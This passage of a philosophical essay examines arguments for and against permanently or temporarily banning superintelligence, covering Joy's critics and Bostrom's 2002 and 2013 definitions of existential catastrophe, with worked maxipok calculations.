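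Kurzweil's most practical answer to Joy was to build defences and give up only the worst designs, but he had no such answer for superintelligence. He could still argue that a ban would sacrifice benefits and be difficult or impossible to enforce, but neither is a reason to think that going ahead would be safe.

### Regulation instead of relinquishment

James Hughes, also a transhumanist, dismissed the idea that free markets would keep people safe. He agreed with Joy that the threats were real and required drastic action. But he objected that no government would carry out a complete ban, because the technologies have too many good uses, and that a ban would also prevent research on defences. He thought voluntary codes were useful only as a first step.

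He proposed international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, track dangerous materials and review some research before publication. States that refused to comply could face anything from economic sanctions to military force. He thought inspecting a "facility" made no sense for AI, so monitoring would have to cover the world's computer networks.

Hughes's proposal is at least as intrusive as Joy's plan, and his own account of arms control shows how hard it would be to set up. The United States and Russia never accepted anytime, anywhere inspections of their nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union had refused to give international inspectors unrestricted access to their biodefence laboratories. Under regulation, states have the advantage of keeping the technology's benefits, but they still have to let inspectors in. Hughes admitted that his proposal might sound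 as quixotic as abolishing the technologies, but argued that there was no other choice.

The difference between regulating superintelligence and banning it may also be small. If an agency refuses to license any superintelligent machine until its makers can show that it is safe, superintelligence is banned for as long as nobody can do so. Hughes doubted that programmers could give a machine reliable moral rules. He expected them to succeed about as often as moral education does with people, though he hoped that failsafes might help.

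He also argued that giving up technology would leave humanity exposed to natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroids. He thought that over several decades this might be riskier than progress. The argument seems more convincing over much longer periods. Large asteroid impacts are so rare that a thirty-year delay adds little risk from them, but a humanity that never developed the means to stop one would eventually be hit.

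### Society as a brake

Xerox's chief scientist, John Seely Brown, and the writer Paul Duguid, who were not transhumanists, thought that Joy and the enthusiasts made the same mistake (*Don't Count Society Out*, 2001). Both sides projected a technology's progress in a straight line and forgot that people would respond to it.

Their main example of such a forecast came from the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat homes, power cars and abolish social classes. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but technical problems, costs, protests and regulation kept the number to about 100.

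Genetically modified crops, a more recent case, seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then activists, regulators and shoppers turned against them, and farmers uprooted their crops for fear that nobody would buy them. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, but faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other grain.

Shoppers' refusal to buy genetically modified corn is a problem for More's claim that people will not give up a technology with great benefits. So is Kurzweil's complaint that activists had delayed a vitamin-enriched rice by at least five years. Neither case needed a totalitarian government. But a delay is not a permanent ban, and shoppers could refuse the corn because somebody was trying to sell it to them, so they could not stop a secret laboratory in the same way.

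Brown and Duguid also argued that self-copying machines would at first be weak and depend on special environments, which people could control. This argument is more reassuring about nanobots than about intelligent software, whose environment is the computers that people keep running for their own purposes. Brown and Duguid noted, when discussing computer viruses, that users can switch their computers off. Joy worried that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that they would not dare switch them off.

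They were most dismissive about robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. The argument about language no longer holds, because machines now converse fluently, and any forecast based on what machines cannot yet do has to be revised as they improve.

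Brown and Duguid thought Joy's solution was for principled scientists to refuse dangerous work, and they found it weak. Joy had asked for that, but he had also asked for international inspections, so his position was closer to theirs than they suggested. They wanted new institutions like those Americans had founded in response to industrialisation and nuclear power, and they thought delay and caution could be valuable when speed was part of the problem. They hoped Joy's warning would help prevent what he predicted.

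### If people could lift the ban

Many of these objections are to permanent relinquishment, or to relinquishment of unspecified length. More's argument that survival is not enough is much weaker against a ban that people could lift later, because progress would resume. His argument about ageing keeps its force, because a fifty-year pause is long enough for most of today's adults to die, though the pause would cause only the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The disarmament objection applies in full while the ban lasts, since a rival who cheats for ten years may gain a decisive lead. A government may also refuse to give up the sweeping powers it acquired to enforce a temporary ban.

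In remarks excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos asked how anyone could decide in advance which technologies to give up when people still could not say whether cars had been good for society. But the same ignorance makes it hard to know that going ahead is wise. People can reverse a mistaken ban, while Kurzweil accepted that nobody could recall an AI that was improving itself.

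Kurzweil did allow for "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums". His model was the pause biologists took in the 1970s, when they feared that gene splicing might put genes for poisons into easily transmitted germs. After ten months they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and resumed their research. Kurzweil knew of no reported accidents in the next thirty years.

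The biologists could stop waiting because they found precautions that satisfied them. Kurzweil believed that no purely technical precaution would work against strong AI, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's measures. If he was right, a moratorium on superintelligence that lasted until someone had a reliable technical safeguard would never end.

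## Bostrom's definition of 2002: survival without posthumanity as a disaster

Under Bostrom's March 2002 definition, a permanent moratorium would be an existential disaster even if it killed nobody. He reached this definition by sorting risks according to scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be one person, a local group or all of humanity. Its intensity is endurable if people can recover from the harm or cope with it, and terminal if the harm kills them or cripples them for good, taking away most of their chance of living "the sort of life they aspire to". For one person, a car theft is endurable, while a fatal crash or a lifetime in prison is terminal.

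An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defined it as one whose adverse outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...". The second half of the definition covers a species that, like the prisoner in the example, could survive for a very long time and still lose the life it could have had.

A loss has to be permanent to count as an existential disaster. Bostrom considered a stifling religious era endurable, even if it covered the whole world, as long as it passed. He also considered a ten-year Nazi-style empire endurable, though extremely horrible. Leaving aside his remark about the people who would die while they waited, a fifty-year ban on superintelligence would therefore not be an existential disaster unless it led to something permanent.

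### Potential for what?

The definition leaves open what humanity has the potential for. Bostrom filled this in when he divided existential disasters into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- In a crunch, human life goes on, but something permanently thwarts humanity's potential to develop into posthumanity.
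- In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses all or nearly all of what we value.

Bostrom used "posthumanity" to mean a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology, with much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours. Nobody can become posthuman without advanced technology, so giving it up permanently counts as a disaster, of the kind he called a "crunch", even if humanity survives.

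This conclusion depends on reading "potential" as the potential to become posthuman, and Bostrom did not argue for that reading in the paper. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in justice, art or friendship could accept the general definition and still deny that a peaceful million years on Earth would be a disaster.

The following year, in *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that our brains may shut us out of valuable ways of living, just as chimpanzees' brains keep them from understanding human ambitions or philosophy. He used the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. On this theory, a posthuman life could already be a value for people who don't want one, because they have never known what it is like.

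Lewis's theory also helps with a difficulty in the 2002 paper. People who willingly give up posthumanity don't seem to lose "the sort of life they aspire to", so calling their loss terminal is odd. Bostrom could reply that they are mistaken about what they would aspire to if they knew more. But they might be right, since people who knew posthuman life perfectly might still turn it down. In *Transhumanist Values* he claimed only a "serious possibility" that something very precious lies beyond the human range. That possibility is a good reason to find out, but it doesn't establish that staying human would be a disaster.

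A ban on superintelligent machines would not necessarily lead to a crunch, because humanity might still become posthuman by biological means. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that posthumans could be wholly artificial minds, enhanced copies of human minds running on computers, or biological people after many smaller improvements. People who lived for thousands of years and thought far better than anyone does today would be posthuman, and the result might be a shriek rather than a crunch. A ban on superintelligence of every kind is much more likely to produce a crunch, because it would also rule out biological people who thought well enough to count as superintelligent.

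### The list of crunches

Bostrom named four causes of a crunch, roughly in order of probability, and added a catch-all for anything unforeseen. The most likely was the exhaustion of the resources that survivors would need to rebuild after a collapse.

Bostrom's next scenario was "Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress". His example of such a government was a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that makes itself safe from revolt, and he compared it to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Progress could also stop without a world government. Bostrom noted that many regions have great difficulty building institutions that support growth, and that progress has often stood still or gone backwards for long periods. If the whole world became stuck in this way, humanity might stagnate without anyone having decided that it should.

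He called the third cause "dysgenic" pressures: people of high intellectual achievement might have fewer children than others, making the species more fertile and less intelligent over time. He mostly dismissed this because IQ scores had risen over the past century and human evolution is so slow that other developments would overtake it. The last cause was technological arrest, in which the technical difficulties of becoming posthuman prove insurmountable.

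Deliberately giving up advanced technology appears on this list only as the policy of a regime that Bostrom labeled misguided. He had no entry for people who understand what they are giving up, debate it for a generation and freely vote to stay human. Their society might count as a static social equilibrium or belong in the catch-all. It would be a crunch either way, because the definition does not depend on motives or consent. Bostrom did not say whether a collective decision to give up advanced technology could ever be wise.

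Bostrom was more careful about extinction. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope that humanity will one day choose to stop reproducing. He thought this very unlikely, but added that if it really were better not to exist, the outcome should not count as an existential disaster, and that only an "erroneous" collective suicide would. He acknowledged that his category of bangs rests on the assumption that being alive is not worse than not being alive.

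Bostrom's definitions of shrieks and whimpers already depend on what is desirable or what we value. He could have added a similar condition to crunches, so that staying human permanently would not be an existential disaster if it really were better than becoming posthuman. He never used the word "adverse" to exclude a crunch that people had good reason to choose, although a reader might find such a condition there, since the general definition covers only adverse outcomes.

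The omission is more noticeable because transhumanists defend the right of individuals to make this choice. In the FAQ, Bostrom wanted a world that respects people who remain unenhanced, and he suggested that some groups might form secluded societies to pursue traditional ways of life. If everyone on Earth and all their descendants made this choice, each choice would deserve respect, but together they would put humanity in the same broad category as extinction. These views are compatible, because we can respect people's right to make a choice that we think is terrible. One could also argue that nothing has thwarted these people's potential, as long as each generation could still choose differently. But it is less clear that they could if they have never developed the technology.

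*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the critical book on existential risk studies *Calamity Theory*, attacks Bostrom's classification. Bostrom advised aiming for an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster, and the chapter replies that on his definition "To just be okay is not okay." It also criticises him for leaving genocide out of the existential category. Bostrom did class genocide as terminal, but for a people rather than for all of humanity. His scheme sorts disasters by how many people they affect and whether anyone can recover, not by how morally horrific they are. Still, many readers will find it strange that a contented humanity can be in a worse category than a genocide, and the difference in scope does little to explain why.

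### "Because of the way we have defined existential risks"

Later in the paper, Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25 percent and concluded that the greatest dangers of the next couple of centuries would come from advanced technology. But he warned against blaming technology for these dangers. "Because of the way we have defined existential risks", he wrote, a failure to develop technological civilisation would also be an existential disaster. Humanity would therefore have no chance of avoiding one without technology, but "some chance" with it.

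Bostrom openly said that the claim about failing to develop follows from how he worded the definition. If the definition counted only extinction, a humanity without advanced technology would have a good chance of avoiding disaster over the next century or two. Bostrom noted that the species had survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, though he cautioned that survivors will always look back on a record of survival, whatever the odds were. Asteroids would make the chance much worse over many millions of years, but that argument rests on facts about asteroids rather than on the definition, and he did not make it in this passage.

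So the passage gives no independent reason to think that a world without advanced technology would be bad. But anyone who accepts the definition cannot recommend giving up technology for good as a way to avoid existential disaster, because under the definition that has no chance of success. For someone who also accepts maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding such a disaster, even a course with a 99 percent risk of extinction is better, as long as the remaining 1 percent leads to a good posthuman future.

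Bostrom called the failure to develop technological civilisation "technological arrest", but in his list of crunches the term meant only that the transition was too difficult. In a footnote, he wrote that technological arrest "couldn't properly be said to be caused by our activities". That is true if nobody can solve the problem, but not obviously true if people decide to stop working on it. One could argue that refraining from research is not an activity, so a people who lost interest would fit the footnote. But a state that sends inspectors into laboratories is acting, and its ban would have to go under misguided government instead. The word "failure" covers both people who could not develop the technology and people who chose not to, although only the second group made a decision that anyone could criticise.

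Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom seems to have had mainly extinction in mind. He wrote that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century. But if never developing technology is an existential disaster, people ran that risk throughout the Stone Age, when nothing guaranteed they would ever get beyond stone tools.

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, used the same history to argue that technology has made the world far more dangerous. He counted one or two kinds of existential risk before 1945 and 23 in Bostrom's paper. The comparison is weak evidence, because dangers can be divided into any number of kinds. The earlier count is also low only because it leaves out crunches such as technological arrest. Verdoux still preferred the transhumanist programme to broad relinquishment. He thought the programme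 was the safest available route, even though it would make self-annihilation more likely.

### Changing the order instead of banning

Bostrom's policy advice depended less on his definition than on his view of what governments can achieve. Like More and Kurzweil, he doubted that a ban on a lucrative technology could hold, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to make one "100% watertight". A treaty might fail even if every country would benefit from it, because irresponsible states could hold out for more than the others could pay.

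Bostrom limited this claim to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. His main example was destructive nanotechnology, and he did not say whether the claim also covered superintelligence. If building a superintelligence requires a large installation, his reason for expecting people to evade bans is much weaker.

Because he expected some people to evade bans, Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In nanotechnology, defences should come before many independent powers have the means to attack. In biology, governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered an advance neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally,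 unless responsible countries made it and so gained a lead over potential enemies.

Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to promote. It could advise people on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and the first adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by helping people copy human minds into computers, if that turned out to be the better route to superintelligence. He accepted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but wrote that we would have to face them at some point "no matter what".

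Some invented numbers show how much those three words matter. Suppose that superintelligence brings a 20 percent risk of extinction whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology also brings a 20 percent risk, but only 5 percent if a superintelligence is there to help. If superintelligence comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Bostrom's order is better at any level of risk from superintelligence short of certain extinction, because humanity faces that risk in both cases.

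But if humanity never builds a superintelligence, it faces only the 20 percent risk from nanotechnology and has an 80 percent chance of survival. This result depends on the numbers. If nanotechnology carried a 40 percent risk without superintelligence to help, humanity would be safer building superintelligence. Bostrom did not need to make this comparison as long as he was sure that somebody would eventually build one. That prediction could be false, whereas the claim that relinquishment is an existential disaster follows from his definition. If the prediction is false, his argument about the order of technologies no longer shows that humanity should build superintelligence early, or at all.

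The example also assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. If another fifty years of preparation would halve its risk, the added risk of getting it early has to be weighed against its help with nanotechnology.

Verdoux doubted the strategy for a different reason. Planners can choose a safer order for developing technologies only if they foresee the dangers, and he expected advanced technologies to have harmful side effects that nobody had planned for, as fossil fuels did. He also pointed out that defensive nanobots would only restore roughly the level of safety people had before anyone invented the destructive ones.

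Bostrom's support for surveillance creates another difficulty. He wanted people to pursue it "as vigorously as possible", along with information technology and ways of making people more intelligent, partly because it would make regulations easier to enforce. But surveillance could also help keep the misguided world government he described in power forever. He knew that dictators could abuse it and hoped that the public would be able to monitor the people running it. Better surveillance would also make bans harder to evade, so his advice, if governments followed it, would gradually weaken his reason for rejecting bans. In the FAQ, Bostrom acknowledged that whether a ban is enforceable "can change over time", although he still considered differential technological development more promising than a "blanket ban".

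### Force in support of a temporary limit

Bostrom was willing to accept harsh measures if they were temporary. In his example of the newly built assembler, designs for destructive replicators may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. The technology will soon reach hate groups and eventually lone psychopaths. He wanted states to monitor assemblers thoroughly while the temporary limits lasted, and to use force against countries that would not join under any other pressure.

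Bostrom argued that a country's mere decision to go ahead without adequate regulation would be "an act of aggression", because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Other states would then have a responsibility to strike first, using no more force than necessary, and perhaps to compensate the population afterwards. They could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because that demonstration might kill everyone.

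These measures are harsher than the oaths and inspections in Joy's essay, so an objection to coercion can't be why Bostrom rejected permanent bans. The limits on assemblers also show that he thought coercion could work for a while. Unlike a permanent ban, these limits would have to hold only until reliable defences existed.

One could make the same case for a temporary limit on superintelligence, for example if one laboratory were about to build it, others were close behind, and nobody knew how to give it safe goals. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction, but in 2002 he did not extend the argument for temporary limits to it. He came closer in the FAQ, where he wrote that once artificial intelligence approaches the human level, people should promote friendly systems and try to prevent "unfriendly or unreliable" ones. A law enforcing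 this would amount to a conditional prohibition, which the government could lift for any system shown to be reliable.

### How much weight he gave to crunches

Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang. He advised readers to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking, and to look at it more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave no separate figure for crunches; his 25 percent estimate covered existential disasters of every class. A low estimate for crunches fits his doubts about bans. But a global ban that worked would be the kind of slowdown he described, so people would have to revise the estimate as soon as a ban began to succeed.

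The paper does not reply directly to Joy. Bostrom thanked him for discussions and, in a footnote to the list of bangs, cited his article and credited the controversy around it with drawing attention to some of the dangers. He answered Joy by name in the FAQ, where he collected the usual objections to a worldwide ban. One was that the poorest people may be willing to accept more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. This is a fair complaint against rich countries that would impose a ban on everyone else, but it is less persuasive when the risk is extinction, because people who accept that risk also impose it on everyone who would refuse it.

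## Bostrom's definition of 2013: never reaching technological maturity

In Bostrom's 2002 paper, missing posthumanity looked like a disaster only to readers who accepted it as humanity's goal. In 2013 he used a different standard, technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. He expected that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology, copy brains into computers and create superintelligent artificial minds.

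He sorted existential catastrophes into four classes by their relation to this standard:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can feasibly put this right.
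- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently.

"Humanity" here means all Earth-originating intelligent life, including whatever people may turn themselves into.

Permanent stagnation replaced the category that Bostrom called a "crunch" in 2002. It can take the form of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Bostrom's example of plateauing is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A peaceful agreement never to go beyond today's level would also be plateauing.

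### A higher standard than posthumanity

If humanity banned all superintelligence but used biotechnology to let people live for thousands of years, those people would be posthuman in Bostrom's 2002 sense, so the ban would probably not lead to a crunch. Under his 2013 definition, they would still be stagnating if their economy and their control over nature stayed far below what is feasible. The 2013 definition therefore counts more kinds of relinquishment as catastrophes than the 2002 one.

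The change also weakens one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that relinquishment could not last. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) considered what could keep technology permanently below the posthuman level. He ruled out the laws of physics, which seem to permit posthuman societies. He also doubted that the work would be too difficult, because a long series of feasible steps can be completed given enough time, and because biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would all have to fail to reach that level.

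The remaining possibility was that humanity might "decide" to stop, but Bostrom saw four obstacles. Enough people would have to turn against innovation. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground group. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or more, several times as long as writing has existed. Finally, the means of enforcing it could not itself make society posthuman. He thought that if a government used mind-control technology on everyone to prevent change, this might alter the human condition so deeply that society would already count as posthuman.

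This fourth obstacle mostly disappears if the standard is technological maturity. A government that drugs its population into obedience may have changed the human condition, but it is still far from the greatest possible control over nature. In 2013 Bostrom named ubiquitous surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" as techniques that might make a stagnant regime impossible to overthrow. The other three obstacles are still good reasons to think permanent relinquishment unlikely.

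### Why the motive makes no difference

Bostrom defines the first two classes by purely descriptive criteria, but the other two depend on value judgements. Whether humanity has stagnated permanently depends only on whether it survived and whether it ever reached technological maturity. It therefore makes no difference whether humanity stopped because of a unanimous vote or a dictator's ban.

The unanimous vote might be a mistake. Bostrom imagined a fully reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. He wrote that even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would risk choosing a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed. People run this risk whether they agree to give up superintelligence or to build it. Even if the vote to stop were wise, it would still lead to an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defined the term.

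Oddly, the descriptive criteria let us call a peaceful vote for permanent relinquishment an existential catastrophe without a value judgement, but we need one to call a machine takeover an existential catastrophe. Suppose a superintelligence kills every human and goes on to settle the galaxy. Since "humanity" covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, it has arguably survived and reached maturity. Bostrom discussed machines that replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, and he put them under flawed realization. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of maxipok, similarly treats an AI takeover as compatible with the survival of human-originating civilisation, even if every human dies.

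The criteria also fit awkwardly with the general definition in the same paper, where Bostrom wrote of destroying humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" was not in the 2002 definition. If the best possible future were one in which people stayed roughly as they are, permanent stagnation would not destroy any potential for desirable development, so it would not meet the general definition even though it met the criteria for the second class.

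The required severity of the loss raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom required an existential catastrophe to be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and to affect all or almost all future generations. But a contented humanity without superintelligence might live as well as people do now, or better. Its quality of life would be lower only in comparison with lives that nobody will ever lead. Bostrom nevertheless wrote that stagnation was of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, a claim about value that rests on the simple version of the total view he had assumed for the sake of argument.

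In a later interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that a surveillance dystopia nobody could overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe "if it were sufficiently bad". The 2013 criteria for stagnation contain no such condition. The remark is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because he was speaking informally and may have been thinking of a society with mature technology. Whether such a society counts as an existential catastrophe does depend on how bad it is.

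Bostrom removed some of the strangeness by allowing that one existential catastrophe may be worth accepting to prevent a worse one. But in his example the worse catastrophe was otherwise certain, so the example doesn't help someone who thinks extinction is only likely.

### Having the ability and declining to use it

In his fourteenth note, Bostrom counts a civilisation as technologically mature if it could "easily and quickly" develop and deploy its technologies once it decided to.

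Imagine two civilisations that never build a superintelligence. The first has the designs, computers and trained engineers to finish one within a year, but every generation votes not to. The second has burned the designs and closed the laboratories, and its people watch one another so closely that nobody can start again. People might be equally happy in both. But the first civilisation may be technologically mature, if its other capabilities are good enough, while the second has stagnated.

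Under this definition, relinquishment therefore counts as an existential catastrophe less often than it first appears, but the exceptions are risky. In the first civilisation, a single hidden laboratory could break the ban within a year. Anyone who believes that one superintelligence could kill everybody would feel safer in the second. Joy wanted people to forgo certain knowledge, which would move them towards the second civilisation. The measures that make a ban secure also make it more likely to count as an existential catastrophe.

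The kind of ban a parliament might actually pass falls between these two cases. Research stops, but the universities stay open, and a later government could restart the work and finish it in a century. Bostrom did not say how long "quickly" could be, though a century is hardly quick in the ordinary sense. This civilisation is not mature, but it has not stagnated permanently either, because it may still lift the ban. Whether humanity "never" reaches maturity depends on its whole history, so people living under such a ban could not tell whether it was a catastrophe or a delay.

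The first civilisation could still suffer a different class of existential catastrophe, flawed realization. As an example, Bostrom described a small population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem although it has great technological capabilities that it doesn't use. A happy population that declines to use its capabilities might, on the total view, also realise only a small part of the possible value. But its situation could be remedied as long as people could vote differently next time. Whether it had failed would depend on what one values and on whether the refusal had become irreversible.

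Extinction after technological maturity also falls outside the first two classes. Bostrom even thought that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, for the unlikely case that it decided, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end was best. If a mature humanity chose this, its extinction would not be premature, and it would count as subsequent ruination only if the choice destroyed good prospects. The definition requires no such judgement about people who choose to live on without ever gaining the ability to build a superintelligence.

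### Maturity without superintelligence

Bostrom wrote that a technologically mature civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers. He was explaining why such a civilisation would be good at foreseeing dangers, and he did not argue that maturity was impossible without superintelligence. He had a reason to connect the two, since a civilisation of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent everything else would already count as mature. This shows that superintelligence could be enough for maturity, but it does not show that maturity requires it.

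A ban that covered only machines would leave the biological route to superintelligence open. If the ban covered every kind of superintelligence, ordinary human researchers would have to develop the remaining technologies themselves. They would have plenty of time, and Bostrom's 2009 argument about difficult technologies applies here: if a problem divides into manageable steps, people will eventually solve it, even if they need a hundred thousand years.

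Some steps toward technological maturity, however, may be beyond any human mind. A thousand chimpanzees would not discover calculus in a million years, and some designs may be as far beyond us as calculus is beyond them. If so, permanently giving up superintelligence means never reaching technological maturity, no matter how long people work.

Bostrom also proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Better instruments and deeper understanding would make even neglected technologies easy to develop. He acknowledged that the conjecture could be false, for instance if some possible technology were too difficult ever to develop.

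Suppose that the conjecture is true and that humanity bans only the building of superintelligence. Neuroscience and computing keep improving until a small team could build one in a few months. The ability is then available in the sense of the fourteenth note, and humanity could be technologically mature without having built one. But the ban would by then be very hard to enforce. To keep it enforceable over such long periods, governments would probably have to stop much of the surrounding research too, which would make stagnation far more likely. Whether a narrow ban is an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition therefore depends on what unaided human minds can achieve and on how much other research the ban prevents.

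### Building, delaying and never building

In 2013 Bostrom suggested his maxipok rule to people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind. The rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He said it was not "a principle of absolute validity". An example with invented numbers shows what the rule implies for superintelligence.

Suppose building a superintelligence now carries a 30 percent risk of existential catastrophe. If humanity waits several decades, there is a 5 percent risk that a war, a plague or something else causes an existential catastrophe in the meantime, but safety research cuts the risk of building one to 10 percent. Humanity could also decide never to build one.

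| Choice | Calculation | Chance of an acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 − 0.30 | 70 percent |
| Delay, then build | 0.95 × 0.90 | 85.5 percent |
| Never build | zero by definition | 0 percent |

Permanent relinquishment comes last although it kills nobody, and it draws level only if building is certain to end in catastrophe.

Delay comes first in the table, but a delay may turn into permanent relinquishment. People might lose interest, or an enforcement agency might become too powerful for anyone to abolish. Call the chance of this *p*, assuming humanity survives the wait. Delay then has an 85.5 percent × (1 − *p*) chance of an acceptable outcome, which falls below 70 percent when *p* exceeds about 18 percent. In general, delay is the better choice if

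(1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) > 1 − *r*

where *r* is the risk of building now, *w* is the risk during the wait, and *s* is the risk of building afterwards.

If waiting doesn't make building safer, delay gives at best a 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 percent, chance of an OK outcome, and humanity should build at once. If building now is extremely dangerous, a much higher chance of permanence is acceptable. Suppose the risk is 90 percent now and 60 percent after the wait. Building now gives a 10 percent chance, while delay gives 0.95 × 0.40, or 38 percent, if the ban ends, so delay is better unless *p* exceeds about 74 percent. A follower of maxipok can therefore support a ban that will probably be permanent, but not one that is certain to be.

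Nobody knows the real value of *p*. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the UnHerd interview, Bostrom thought it unlikely but possible that people would overreact to the dangers and never build artificial general intelligence, which he considered a tragedy. "Unlikely" could mean 2 percent or 25 percent, and the right choice in the first example is different for those two figures.

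### What the numbers assume

The score of zero for never building superintelligence assumes that humanity cannot reach technological maturity without it. If humanity had a 40 percent chance of reaching maturity without superintelligence and without some other catastrophe, never building it would score 40 percent. That would be higher than the score for building now whenever the risk of building exceeded 60 percent.

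The table also leaves out any loss from waiting other than the risk. On the total view this is nearly right. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom acknowledged that every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. On a person-affecting view, the loss from waiting matters much more.

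The 30 percent has to cover everything that could go wrong once people build superintelligence, including a flawed realization in which machines waste the future. The table assumes that humanity's success is secure if none of this happens. If another danger remained afterwards, building and delaying would both score lower, but never building would still score zero.

A more basic assumption is that all acceptable outcomes are equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that maxipok is sound only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do. The paper calls this condition Dichotomy and considers it doubtful, partly because different groups may divide the resources of space and use them for very different purposes, so that the value of the future as a whole is somewhere in between.

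In one of the paper's cases, governments can remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would make the future 5 percent worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean forming the world government, because the rule is only to minimise the chance of catastrophe.

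A delay could have the same kind of side effect. If the institutions that enforced it made every later future 20 percent worse, delaying would be worth 0.855 × 80, or about 68, compared with 70 for building now, but maxipok would still favour delay. The side effect could also be good. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, perhaps through international limits on computing power, to give people more time to think before making irreversible decisions.

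Maxipok also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, and this matters most for relinquishment. If success is worth 100, extinction 0, and a peaceful future without superintelligence *v*, then building at a 30 percent risk of extinction has an expected value of 70, and never building is better if *v* exceeds 70. At a 99 percent risk, never building is better if *v* exceeds 1. Maxipok in effect sets *v* at zero. That is a reasonable approximation on the total view, because a mature civilisation could support so many more lives, but many people would put *v* well above 1.

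A thought experiment in *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests why. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who live freely and happily, with no wars and very little suffering. Intuitively, a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of a better future would not be worth taking, however good that future was. Science and technology still advance in this utopia, but suppose that progress levelled off for good and nothing else changed. Most people would probably still refuse the gamble, even though maxipok implies that they should take it.

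The intuition does not settle the matter. One could justify it by claiming that there is an upper limit to how good the world can be and that the utopia is already close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that, on such a view, the best thing to do today would depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, which seems absurd.

One commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* argued that the principle may be a useful heuristic even if its strong version is false. This is a fair defence of Bostrom, who had warned readers not to treat the rule as absolute, but it helps less with permanent relinquishment. A rule that ignores differences between catastrophes may work well for deciding which asteroid programme to fund, but badly for choosing between a risk of extinction and certain stagnation.

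A supporter of relinquishment might want to choose the action with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. The worst result of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of a ban may seem to be stagnation. Bostrom rejected maximin because extinction is possible whatever we do. For example, a physical catastrophe that began a billion years ago in a remote galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. If every action could end in extinction, the best worst case is to have enjoyed the time left, so maximin implies that everyone should start partying. That is a good objection to maximin, but a person can give extra weight to bad outcomes without caring only about the worst one.

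### The rocket in midair

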